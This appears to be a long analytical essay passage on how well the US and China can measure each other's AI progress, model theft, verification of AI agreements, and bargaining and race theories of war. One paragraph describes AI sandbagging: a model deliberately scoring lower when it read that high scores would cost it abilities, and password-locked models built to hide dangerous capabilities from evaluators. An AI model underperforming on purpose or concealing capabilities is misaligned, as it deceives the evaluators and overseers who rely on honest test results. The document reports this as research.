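Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro finished within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, so developers could not have trained their models on its tasks. An evaluator who used only the mathematics tests would have concluded that China had caught up.

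Developers choose which results to report and tend to choose flattering ones. The tests in DeepSeek's report put V4 Pro level with American models that were only about two months old. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own software test. CAISI also has an interest in the results, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the restrictions on chip sales. But it fixed its list of tests before it saw DeepSeek's results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

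Percentage gaps can also mislead, because many scales have no natural zero. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro's 460-point deficit is 37% of GPT-5.5's score. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model's score, the odds of solving each task would not change, but the deficit would fall to 20%. A 3% gap could therefore be tiny or very large, depending on the scale.

The reactions to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July show how much this can matter. The day after the release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a ranking by the testing site Arena. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, noted that K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind two American models.

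A week later the British and American testing institutes reached a much less dramatic conclusion about K3's hacking ability, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never took control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only a few tests, all of them on hacking. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that a preliminary score on Epoch's index also put K3 exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models.

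Analysts also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence found that it had shrunk from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek's September release. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*, that the British institute had found the best open models four to seven months behind on short hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on extended tasks. But the Council on Foreign Relations thought in the spring that the gap might be widening, because American companies were using AI to build their next models faster. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index, above the earlier trend.

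None of these estimates covers how many copies of its AI each side could run or how well its armed forces would use them. Outsiders can roughly estimate the number of copies from chip counts. Wang's estimate that the United States has seven times as much computing capacity as China is close to Epoch's, which gives the United States 72% and China 10%. But there is no public test of how well an army uses AI, and armies would not want one.

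Even a perfectly accurate figure for the gap would also leave out where Chinese ability comes from. According to tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, that ability is a mix of what China produces using its own chips, talent and data and what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A strategist would similarly ask how it would change if China were cut off from these American sources, or had just stolen a model.

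### Models that outsiders cannot test properly

Public comparisons leave out unreleased models such as Mythos Preview, and a Chinese military laboratory would have even less reason than Anthropic to publish its best work. The published gap could therefore be too large or too small, depending on which country is holding back more.

Outsiders know the open-weight Chinese models best. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips and reproduced one of the developer's results to check that it had set the model up correctly. Chinese evaluators can pay to use a closed American model, but they cannot examine its weights or remove its safeguards. Washington therefore probably knows more about China's released models than Beijing knows about America's. If China stole a model, it would put the copy on its own computers and have no reason to release it, so this advantage would not help Washington assess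 the copy.

Even a model that evaluators can test may perform below its ability. In an experiment published in December 2024 by Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got far more arithmetic problems wrong when it came across a document warning that a high score would lead its operators to remove some of its abilities. Other researchers trained models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. A government could publish a model with such a lock, and foreign evaluators would underestimate it. Evaluators with the weights could often break the lock by training the model on a few correct answers, but they would first have to suspect it was there.

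### The surprise of January 2025

DeepSeek was little known outside the industry when it released R1 on January 20, 2025. American technology stocks then lost $1 trillion in value, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, whereas Sputnik had surprised only the public in 1957. The Cipher Brief, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), took the officials' surprise as a sign that American intelligence agencies had not warned them.

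DeepSeek had not hidden much. In late December 2024 it published V3, the model from which it made R1, and reported in a paper that it had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips. Intelligence agencies and investors had a month to read the paper. They were probably surprised anyway because they expected a strong model to need far more compute.

Epoch's data show that expectation was misleading. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train R1, and that Elon Musk's xAI used nearly 90 times as many, about 3.5 × 10²⁶, to train Grok 3, which came out a month later. Yet R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch's index and an early version of Grok 3 scored 138.7, so an analyst who ranked the two by compute would have got the order wrong. The comparison favors DeepSeek, because DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason step by step before answering, which that version of Grok 3 didn't do.

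### Four obstacles to watching a rival's AI

An AI Frontiers article critiquing MAIM uses R1 to illustrate a general difficulty, that rivals cannot easily see what the other is doing. MAIM is the proposal that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, which only works if each side has that visibility. The article gives four reasons to doubt that they do.

Governments mostly watch chips, computing power and data centers, which are poor guides to a rival's AI progress because a developer may also get ahead through a better algorithm, a new model design or more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's R1 fits this pattern, since it performed well even though the computing resources visible to outsiders were small.

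AI may also progress too fast for analysts to keep up. When CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, 2026, the model was no longer the best from a Chinese developer, because Moonshot had released the stronger Kimi K3 the day before. CAISI had worked quickly for a government body, and it had a public model to study. Analysts would take longer to infer the existence of a secret model from fragmentary evidence.

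There are also many places to watch. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, some with several sites, and more in Europe. Gul describes dozens of strong Chinese developers, any of which might surprise observers next year. The article argues that watching is easier for China, because American laboratories have lax security and Chinese companies have to assist their government on request. It offers little evidence about how hard Chinese laboratories are to penetrate, and little could be public. It also acknowledges that the Chinese practice of releasing open models helps American observers.

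The last problem is that spying on a rival's AI looks like stealing it. An American company that found an intruder in its network would see much the same signs whether the intruder came to read the training records and report on the company's progress or to copy the model's weights. During the Cold War, the two superpowers could tolerate each other's reconnaissance satellites because a satellite could photograph a missile silo but not steal the missile. It is much harder to imagine Washington tolerating Chinese intelligence officers inside Anthropic's computers on the ground that they were only observing.

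These obstacles can lead to two opposite mistakes, a false alarm or a missed warning, and AI Frontiers gives an example of each. In the first, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington sabotages the project and China retaliates. In the second, American spies overlook a powerful new model design, and China gets to superintelligence first.

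False alarms could easily outnumber real ones, because dangerous projects are presumably rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that China has 500 large data centers and 10 of them house a project that would alarm Washington. Even if American analysts did impressively well, correctly flagging 90% of those 10 and wrongly flagging only 10% of the others, they would flag nine dangerous sites and 49 harmless ones, so about five out of six alarms would be false. The analysts could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but then they would miss more of the dangerous sites.

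Deliberate deception would make both mistakes more likely. According to AI Frontiers, a state that fears sabotage will pretend to be weaker than it is. Khrushchev did the opposite when he boasted about his missiles. Chinese AI companies currently have a reason to exaggerate because they want customers, but a secret government project would have a reason to seem less advanced or to stay hidden. American analysts would have to correct for exaggeration in public claims and for understatement in whatever they learned about secret work.

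Misjudging the rival's progress by a few months, like lagging a few months behind after a theft, matters most if AI improves in sudden leaps. AI Frontiers argues that a breakthrough to superintelligence could be complete before the other side noticed it.

### The case that a large project cannot hide

Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be very hard to conceal. They consider whether the United States could avoid provoking an attack while racing for it by misleading its rivals about its progress. They reject this because laboratories can't reliably protect even their model weights from a capable state, so they could hardly hide that a project existed. Rivals could also track its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity, and its data centers would be large enough for satellites to see.

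This argument is good for the largest projects, because a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts needs power lines, substations and cooling equipment that nobody can build in secret. It is weaker for a project the size of DeepSeek's. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have needed about three megawatts with cooling, roughly what a medium-sized factory uses. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge the problem in a footnote. A project becomes harder to detect if developers learn to spread a training run over many sites, or if better algorithms make the runs much smaller.

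Their argument is also about whether a project exists, while Waltz's premise is about how strong it is. A satellite may show that a Chinese company has finished a very large data center, but it will not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, or how good the model is.

Insecure weights can also give one rival a better view of the other's AI. If Chinese intelligence can get into American laboratories, China will have a fairly good idea of how strong the American models are. Washington would need the same access to Chinese laboratories to know as much. If access is lopsided, one side has to guess at the other's strength, whereas in Waltz's account both rivals can judge each other.

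### Whether AI can be made visible

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's satellites count their missiles, and similar agreements might make AI easier to measure. Katzke and Futerman summarize a 2023 article on dual-use technology by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that whether such agreements are possible depends on two features of the technology. One is how easily an inspector can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and the other is how deeply it is integrated into a country's economy and armed forces.

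When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, arms inspectors need close access to tell them apart. If the technology is also widespread, that access lets them learn all sorts of other things. A ballistic missile submarine poses neither problem, because it has no civilian use and a navy can keep it apart from everything else. AI poses both, because the same model on the same chips can help a bank find flaws in its software or help an army exploit them, and businesses, ministries and military staffs all use AI. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

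To learn what an AI model can do, an inspector would need to test it without restrictions, and preferably to have its weights. But a state that shared the weights to show its strength would be giving away the model.

Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work. They are more hopeful about a ban on developing superintelligence, because developing it would require the largest data centers and, until someone succeeded, superintelligence would not be part of anyone's economy. A state could also protect its secrets by keeping those data centers separate from the ones its armed forces use. But the largest data centers are commercial. AI companies train each new model for the customers who use the current one, so it would be hard to say when ordinary product development became a superintelligence project.

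They also argue that the checks would not have to be very reliable. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both refrain from building superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one refrains, it gets 0 and the racer gets 2. (Their printed table swaps the last two numbers, which would make refraining the best choice whatever the rival did.) If *p* is the probability that the rival refrains, a state can expect 10*p* from refraining and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Refraining is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. If those payoffs were right, even weak evidence of the rival's good faith would be enough to justify refraining.

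But the paper's payoffs make being the only one without superintelligence hardly worse than being in a race. That fits poorly with its own assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Suppose instead that being left behind scores −40 and racing alone scores 8. If *p* is the probability that the rival refrains, refraining gives 50*p* − 40 and racing gives 7*p* + 1. A state should then refrain only if it is at least 95% sure that its rival will too, which would require very good verification.

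Researchers have proposed building some of the checks into the chips. To help detect smuggling, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a signed message from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometers from the server.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. A developer would later give inspectors its account of the training run, and they would check it against the fingerprints and repeat small parts of the run. They could find out whether the developer had broken a limit on large training runs, although they would need somewhere secure to handle the data. Another proposal would put a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a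 case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The second processor could enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on how many chips may work together.

These ideas would take AI some way out of the dead zone, because a government could prove it was keeping a rule without showing inspectors everything else. But they would take years to put into practice. The millions of chips already in data centers lack the features, and a state that owned the new ones would have plenty of time and skill to tamper with them. China would also have to trust hardware designed by American companies. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market.

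The table sets out what each method could establish if it worked.

| Method | What it could establish | Whether it would expose a stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where the large data centers are and roughly how big | No |
| Production and sales records | Roughly how many chips a country has | No |
| Location checks on chips | Whether chips have crossed a border illegally | Only if the thief ran the model on smuggled chips with this feature, and even then only the smuggling |
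| Fingerprints of training runs | Whether a developer broke a limit on training | No, because the thief can skip the training |
| Limits on linking chips | Whether a large cluster follows agreed rules | No, because a small cluster is enough |
| Tests of released models | How capable the public version is | Only if the thief released it |

A stolen copy is the hardest to detect because most of these methods look for the work of developing a model, which theft avoids. A model the size of Kimi K3 would fit on about 20 chips in three servers, which together draw about 30 kilowatts. Any office building with a server room could house them. If China ran thousands of copies, the chips would be easier to find, but they would look like chips running a Chinese model.

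Inspectors allowed into the building would still have to recognize the stolen model. A fingerprint of the file would match the original only until the thieves trained the model a little further, because changing a single number changes the fingerprint. Comparing the weights themselves would require having the American original and the Chinese copy in the same place, and neither government would want to hand its file to the other. A machine that both governments trusted could compare the files and report only whether they were related, but China would have no reason to agree to this if it had stolen the model. American codebreakers identified Klaus Fuchs from old Soviet cables several years after he had passed on the design of the bomb, and Washington would probably need similar luck to learn about a stolen model.

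## Whether knowing more about a rival makes war less likely

Waltz wanted great powers to judge each other's strength accurately because he thought miscalculation caused wars. If he was right, it is dangerous that Washington and Beijing know so little about each other's AI, and an undetected theft would increase the danger. But an older tradition holds that states behave more carefully when they are unsure what they face. The two views mostly concern different kinds of uncertainty.

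### War as a dispute about measurements

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey made the best-known case that wars come from disagreement about strength in *The Causes of War* (1973), a study of more than two centuries of conflict. In most of these wars, the leaders on both sides expected to win. In others, one side expected to win and the other expected at least to avoid defeat. Blainey wrote that "war itself is a dispute about measurements" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1973). In his account, fighting shows who is stronger, and peace returns when the two sides roughly agree on the answer.

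Blainey thought that a clear preponderance of power prevented wars better than a balance did, which counts against the argument that theft would bring peace. He tested this by looking at the ends of wars, when the distribution of power is easiest to measure. Power was most uneven after decisive victories, and he found that these tended to lead to longer periods of peace. In 1946, for example, it was obvious that Germany was weaker than the United States. By this reasoning, a theft that brought China level with the United States would make it harder for the two countries to agree about who is stronger.

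His evidence is suggestive at best, because decisive victories do more than reveal who is stronger. After 1945 the Allies occupied, disarmed and divided Germany, and any of these could explain why it did not fight them again. The peace after Germany's defeat in 1918 lasted only two decades.

### Uncertainty as a reason for caution

The American political scientist Morton Kaplan gave a more reassuring account of uncertainty in *System and Process in International Politics* (1957). He described a balance-of-power system with at least five great powers, modeled on Europe before 1914. Its members would combine against any state that tried to dominate, but would stop fighting rather than destroy a great power, since they might later need it as an ally. A state considering an attack could not be sure which states would join the other side, which gave it a reason to hold back.

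Deutsch and Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), argued that a government must devote some minimum share of its foreign-policy attention to a rival before the two can drift toward war. If the minimum is 30%, a state with one rival can easily reach it, but a state that divides its attention equally among four rivals gives each only 25%. Deutsch and Singer still expected a world of several powers to destroy itself in the long run, and hoped only that having several powers would delay this. Waltz replied, as Wayman notes, that a government with divided attention is more likely to miscalculate. The attention argument gives little reassurance about the United States and China, since each already watches the other closely and would watch more closely after discovering a theft.

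The best statistical support for the cautious view is Bas and Schub's *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* (2016), which measures how unpredictable a war between two states would be, counting the other states that might join in. By this measure, a war is hardest to predict when several states have similar strength. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) reports that moving from a very predictable system (the 10th percentile) to a very unpredictable one (the 90th) lowered the probability of a conflict from 15.6% to 9.7%. In a second analysis, the expected number of conflicts in a year fell from about 11 to less than one. These drops differ so much that the size of the effect must depend heavily on the statistical model. The conflicts counted are militarized disputes, most of which stop well short of war.

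Even so, the finding counts against Waltz. Bas and Schub think would-be attackers hold back because they cannot tell who will intervene. An attacker would not have this worry in a two-power world, where, according to Waltz, no third state can change the result.

### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon presented a simple model of when uncertainty leads to war. He asked why two sides fight at all, since war destroys lives and property and both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement they would reach after fighting.

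Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory, and war would cost each 0.1. If both think A has an even chance of winning, war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. Any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both better off than war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If A's chance of winning is *p* and the costs of war to A and B are *a* and *b*, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*.

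Now suppose the two disagree about A's chance of winning. A puts it at 0.7, so it demands at least 0.6. B puts it at 0.4, so it will concede at most 0.5. No split satisfies both, and they fight. Bargaining fails whenever A's estimate exceeds B's by more than their combined costs of war. Here the estimates differ by 0.3 and the costs add up to 0.2.

The rule explains how uncertainty can be both calming and dangerous. In the first example, nobody knows who would win, but there is plenty of room for a deal because both sides know the war would be a coin toss. Bas and Schub tried to measure this shared uncertainty, while Blainey was concerned with states that hold different estimates of the odds. A government could be very unsure how a war would go and still be safe if its rival was equally unsure.

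In this model, equality does not itself make peace more likely, because a leader and a follower who agree about the lead can settle as easily as two equals can. If both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.8, the bargaining range runs from 0.7 to 0.9, as wide as before.

The direction of the mistakes also matters, because two sides that each underestimate their own chances have more room to settle than two sides with accurate estimates. If the estimates are reversed, so that A puts its own chance of winning at 0.4 and B puts A's chance at 0.7, both would accept any split that gives A between 0.3 and 0.8. In the missile gap, the United States underestimated its strength relative to the Soviet Union, which may be one reason the error led to overspending instead of war.

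Errors are less dangerous when war would be more destructive. If each side's losses from fighting equaled half the value of what is in dispute, their estimates of the probability of winning would have to differ by more than 1 to rule out a deal, which is impossible. Waltz reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons with a different argument.

An undetected theft makes the United States too optimistic about its chances in a war. Suppose the United States and China are in a dispute over Taiwan, and the United States has a 0.75 chance of winning with its present lead in AI but a 0.5 chance if the two are equal. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much a lead of some months would matter in a war. Each side's war costs are still 0.1.

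| Situation | US estimate of its chance | Chinese estimate of the US chance | Splits both prefer to war (US share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| After an undetected theft | 0.75 | 0.5 | None |
| After a theft both sides know about | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

After the undetected theft, the United States insists on at least 0.65 and China will concede no more than 0.6. The problem in this model is therefore secrecy, and a deal becomes possible again once Washington discovers the theft. The deal would have to be worse for the United States, however, which raises the separate problem of shifting power. The review article *Information, Uncertainty, and War* (2017) lists these two problems as the main causes of war in bargaining theory.

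### Why rivals keep each other guessing

Since disagreement about strength can lead to war, rivals have a reason to share what they know. Fearon thinks rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement means that each side also has reason to hide or exaggerate some of what it knows. A state that seems stronger or more determined than it is may get a better deal, and its rival, knowing this, discounts what it hears. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans to crush Serbia. Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but this had little effect in Berlin. Russia could make its warnings more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilizing its army, but mobilizing brought war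 closer.

Japan's position before its 1904 war with Russia is closer to that of a state with a stolen model. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked at once. His estimate was better because Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian forces in Asia and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. Almost all historians who have studied the case think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army, and if Japan had explained how it expected to win, Russia could have prepared.

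After a theft, China would have a better way to prove its strength, because it could show what the model can do. But that would reveal the theft, and the US government would start preparing its networks for an attacker using the best US model. So China would probably keep quiet, even though this would leave Washington overconfident.

In *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori model two states that start with no private information and choose how heavily to arm before they bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact level of arms, and does so despite the risk of war. By hiding their strength in this way, the two powers in a bipolar world might know less about each other than Waltz expected.

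More confident estimates are not always better, either. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub used declassified documents from Cold War crises to measure American officials' certainty about their opponents' military strength. He argues that certainty makes war less likely when the evidence justifies it, but that leaders often think their information is more precise than it is, in which case greater certainty can make war more likely. He expects this error most often when the people responsible for diplomacy are left out of the estimates and when leaders have never been in combat. An American president who heard that China was "eight months behind" might be more likely to misjudge a crisis than one who heard that experts' estimates ran from two months to nine.

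### Agreement about strength is not enough

Blainey thought that states that agreed about their relative strength were very unlikely to fight. Fearon showed that such states could still fight, because a state also needs to know how much its rival is prepared to suffer.

Suppose A and B agree that each has an even chance of winning a war. War would reduce A's payoff by 0.1, but A does not know whether it would reduce B's by 0.05 or 0.3, and thinks the two equally likely. A can demand 0.55, which B will accept in either case, or 0.8, which B will accept only if war would reduce its payoff by 0.3. If B refuses, they fight, which is worth 0.4 to A. The larger demand therefore gives A an average of 0.6, more than the certain 0.55 from the smaller one, so A makes it and runs a 50% risk of war.

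With less uncertainty, A would play safe. If B's cost were either 0.05 or 0.1, the bold demand would be 0.6 and would bring A an average of only 0.5. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, finds the same pattern in a model where a government must divide resources with an opposing group whose military strength is uncertain. The government chooses a division that guarantees peace when uncertainty is low, but is willing to risk war when it is high. Small errors in what rivals know about each other may therefore do little harm.

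Tests of AI models cannot provide this missing information. CAISI can estimate how well a Chinese model finds software flaws, but not how many ships and soldiers Chinese leaders would give up for Taiwan. Chinese analysts have the same problem with American leaders. This kind of uncertainty would remain even if each government had a full copy of the other's models.

Uncertainty is also too common to predict particular wars. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that if uncertainty causes war, states that stay at peace must often be just as uncertain as states that fight. Otherwise states could tell which disputes were heading for war and would settle them. He compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A secret theft could therefore at most raise the odds of war, just as an open one could at most lower them under Waltz's theory.

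### Why errors matter most near equality

In *Information, Power, and War*, Reed (2003) asked how the balance of power affects uncertainty. In his model, one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing the least its rival will accept. His formal analysis and statistical tests both indicate that information is most lopsided when the two states are close to equal in power, and that this makes military conflict more likely.

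Equality could have this effect because the same percentage error in estimating a rival's strength matters more when the two sides are close. Suppose a state's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined strength. A has a strength of 100, and its estimate of B's strength could be wrong by 20% in either direction. If B's strength is about 10, A's chance of winning is between 89% and 93%, so the error hardly matters. If B's strength is about 100, A's chance is between 45% and 56%. That range is three times as wide, and A cannot tell which side is the favorite.

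Reed's result is a problem for the third step in the argument for theft, which assumes that equal powers see each other clearly. If China moved from a distant second to equality, every American mistake about Chinese AI would matter more. Satellites kept such errors small once the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal, but no comparable instrument exists for AI. The two sides can still reach a deal if war is costly enough, for example if their estimates differ by 11 percentage points and war would cost them a combined 0.2.

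### Races in which knowledge does harm

The models so far concern wars that governments choose to fight, but a dangerous technology can also cause accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Knowing about a rival's progress can make such accidents more likely.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its care, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance that this ends in disaster is 1 minus that team's level of care. The model also includes "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

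The table uses their formulas to give the chance of disaster for two teams. The range of skill is the largest possible difference in skill between the teams, divided by what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. A range of 2 means that a difference in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Enmity | Range of skill | Teams know nobody's skill | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
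|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. A team that knows only its own skill cuts corners if that skill is low, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When everyone's skill is public, a strong leader also cuts corners if it sees a rival close behind. In the last row, though, where enmity is moderate and skill counts for less, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

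In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They use the same kind of curve as CAISI's scoring of AI models, so that a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

The number *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning at *m* = 1 and a 95% chance at *m* = 6. In a very uncertain race, a state gains little by cutting corners. As *m* rises, cutting corners gains it more, and the risk of disaster usually rises too.

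Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities has two opposite effects on safety. If two states learn that they are far apart, the one behind has little reason to take risks to catch up, and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If they learn that they are close, both neglect safety to win. The first effect is stronger in most races, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. With the values used in their main comparison, private knowledge becomes safer once *m*, which measures decisiveness, exceeds about 6. They treat successful espionage as one way for capabilities to become public.

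If both sides knew about a theft, they would be in the second of these situations, level and aware of it. In the most decisive races, where any lead guarantees victory, the leader's level of care equals its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.45 takes half the possible precautions, and with no lead it takes none. Real laboratories would not drop every precaution, but Anthropic's worry that a close race would lead to hasty releases follows the same logic.

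The historical cases in the article fit this only loosely. The United States was in little hurry with its satellite program until the Soviet Union publicly took the lead with Sputnik. It then sped up, and its first attempt to launch a satellite, in December 1957, exploded on the pad. South Africa, by contrast, built its nuclear bombs in secret and set off no race with its rivals. But most of these cases are better evidence that governments spent more or moved faster than that safety suffered.

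Two further findings make theft look worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser of the race also runs the dangerous technology, as it would after a theft, both states take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that a state trailing a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology until it catches up. A theft could let it catch up, and so start using the technology, months sooner.

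Secrecy about the theft would therefore affect the risk of war and the risk of accidents differently. If Washington knew about the theft, the two governments would at least agree about their relative strength, which should make war less likely, but they would also know how close the race was, which could make accidents more likely. If Washington did not know, American laboratories might keep testing carefully because they thought they were still ahead, while Chinese laboratories had reason to hurry and the two governments' estimates of their relative strength moved apart. No model described here includes both risks, so there is no good way to say which effect would be larger.

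The two dangers can also occur together. Suppose Chinese operators use a stolen model to search American networks for information, and it shuts down part of the power grid because they rushed its testing. American officials would have to decide quickly whether this was a malfunction or the start of an attack. They might know exactly how capable the model was, because it was built in the United States, but they could not infer from that what Beijing had intended.

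## Fast shifts in power and the reasons to strike first

Even if American officials knew exactly how strong the Chinese copy was and what Beijing intended, they might still have a reason to attack. Waltz and Blainey worried about governments that misjudge their rivals, but a government can also judge its rival correctly, see that the rival will soon be much stronger, and decide to fight while its own odds are still good. Scholars call this a preventive attack, unlike a preemptive attack, in which a state strikes because it thinks the enemy is about to.

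German leaders thought along these lines in 1914. Russian military power was growing quickly, and they feared that a stronger Russia would get its way in the Balkans and break up Austria-Hungary, their main ally. Russia could have promised to be moderate in the Balkans, but, as Fearon points out, nothing would have held it to that promise once it was stronger, so the promise was not worth making. He doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the fear did make them much more willing to risk war.

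### A promise that the rising state cannot make

Fearon models the problem as two states repeatedly dividing a prize worth 1 in each period. In each period, the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. A war permanently decides who gets the prize, and each side loses *c* once. The declining state would win with probability *p*1 if it fought now and *p*2 if it fought in any later period. Both states discount the future, so 1 in the next period is worth *d* today, and the prize over all periods is worth 1/(1 − *d*).

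If the declining state fights now, it can expect:

*p*1/(1 − *d*) − *c*

If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it this period is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state will offer just enough to prevent a war, so the declining state's future will be worth only what a war would be worth to it by then. Waiting therefore brings at most:

1 + *d* × (*p*2/(1 − *d*) − *c*)

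The declining state attacks if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

*p*1 − *d* × *p*2 − (1 − *d*) > *c*(1 − *d*)²

In an example where *d* = 0.9 and war costs 1, the prize is worth 10 in all. The declining state now has a 0.6 chance of winning, so it expects 5 from war. If that chance will fall to 0.4, the left side is 0.14 and the right side is 0.01, and the state attacks because waiting would bring at most 3.7. If the chance will fall only to 0.55, the left side is 0.005, and the state stays at peace because waiting can bring 5.05.

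Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in four steps of 0.05, one per period. No single step is large enough to cause a war, because the rising state can make up for each small loss by offering a generous share of the prize today. If the whole loss comes at once, even the entire prize for one period is too little to prevent war. The two declines differ only in speed, which is why Waltz's assumption that national rankings change slowly matters so much.

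Both states in this model know all the numbers. Fearon says Blainey's argument is misleading here, because the two go to war while agreeing about their relative strength. The declining state may also go to war without fearing invasion. Fearon's example is the 1991 American war against Iraq. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but with Kuwait's oil, and perhaps Saudi Arabia's, it could have driven a much harder bargain over the oil supply.

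The rising state can avoid the attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, governments expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too. But a concession that is itself a source of power can make the problem worse. Stalin demanded a few tiny islands from Finland in 1939, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Advanced chips pose a similar problem. Washington could try to ease tensions by selling China more of them, but every shipment would strengthen China's position in the next dispute.

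### Only one state to beat

Dale Copeland argued in a 1996 article, and later in a book, that bipolarity makes preventive attacks more tempting. In a world of several great powers, a state that attacks one of them also has to worry about the others, so it will start a major war only if it is well ahead of each rival. Germany was in that position in 1914, when by one estimate Copeland cites it was almost as strong as Britain, France and Russia combined. When there are only two great powers, the attacker has to beat only one, so it can attack when the two are about equal, and sometimes even when it is weaker.

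Copeland thinks major war becomes more likely when a state expects its decline to be deep and inevitable. He judges decline by economic and potential power as well as military power, because a state that is ahead in military power but behind in the other two cannot reverse its decline by spending more on arms. He expects the declining state to start the war, because a rising one would do better to wait. He finds that German leaders put off starting both world wars until they saw Germany declining, and that a declining power brought on each of seven earlier major wars.

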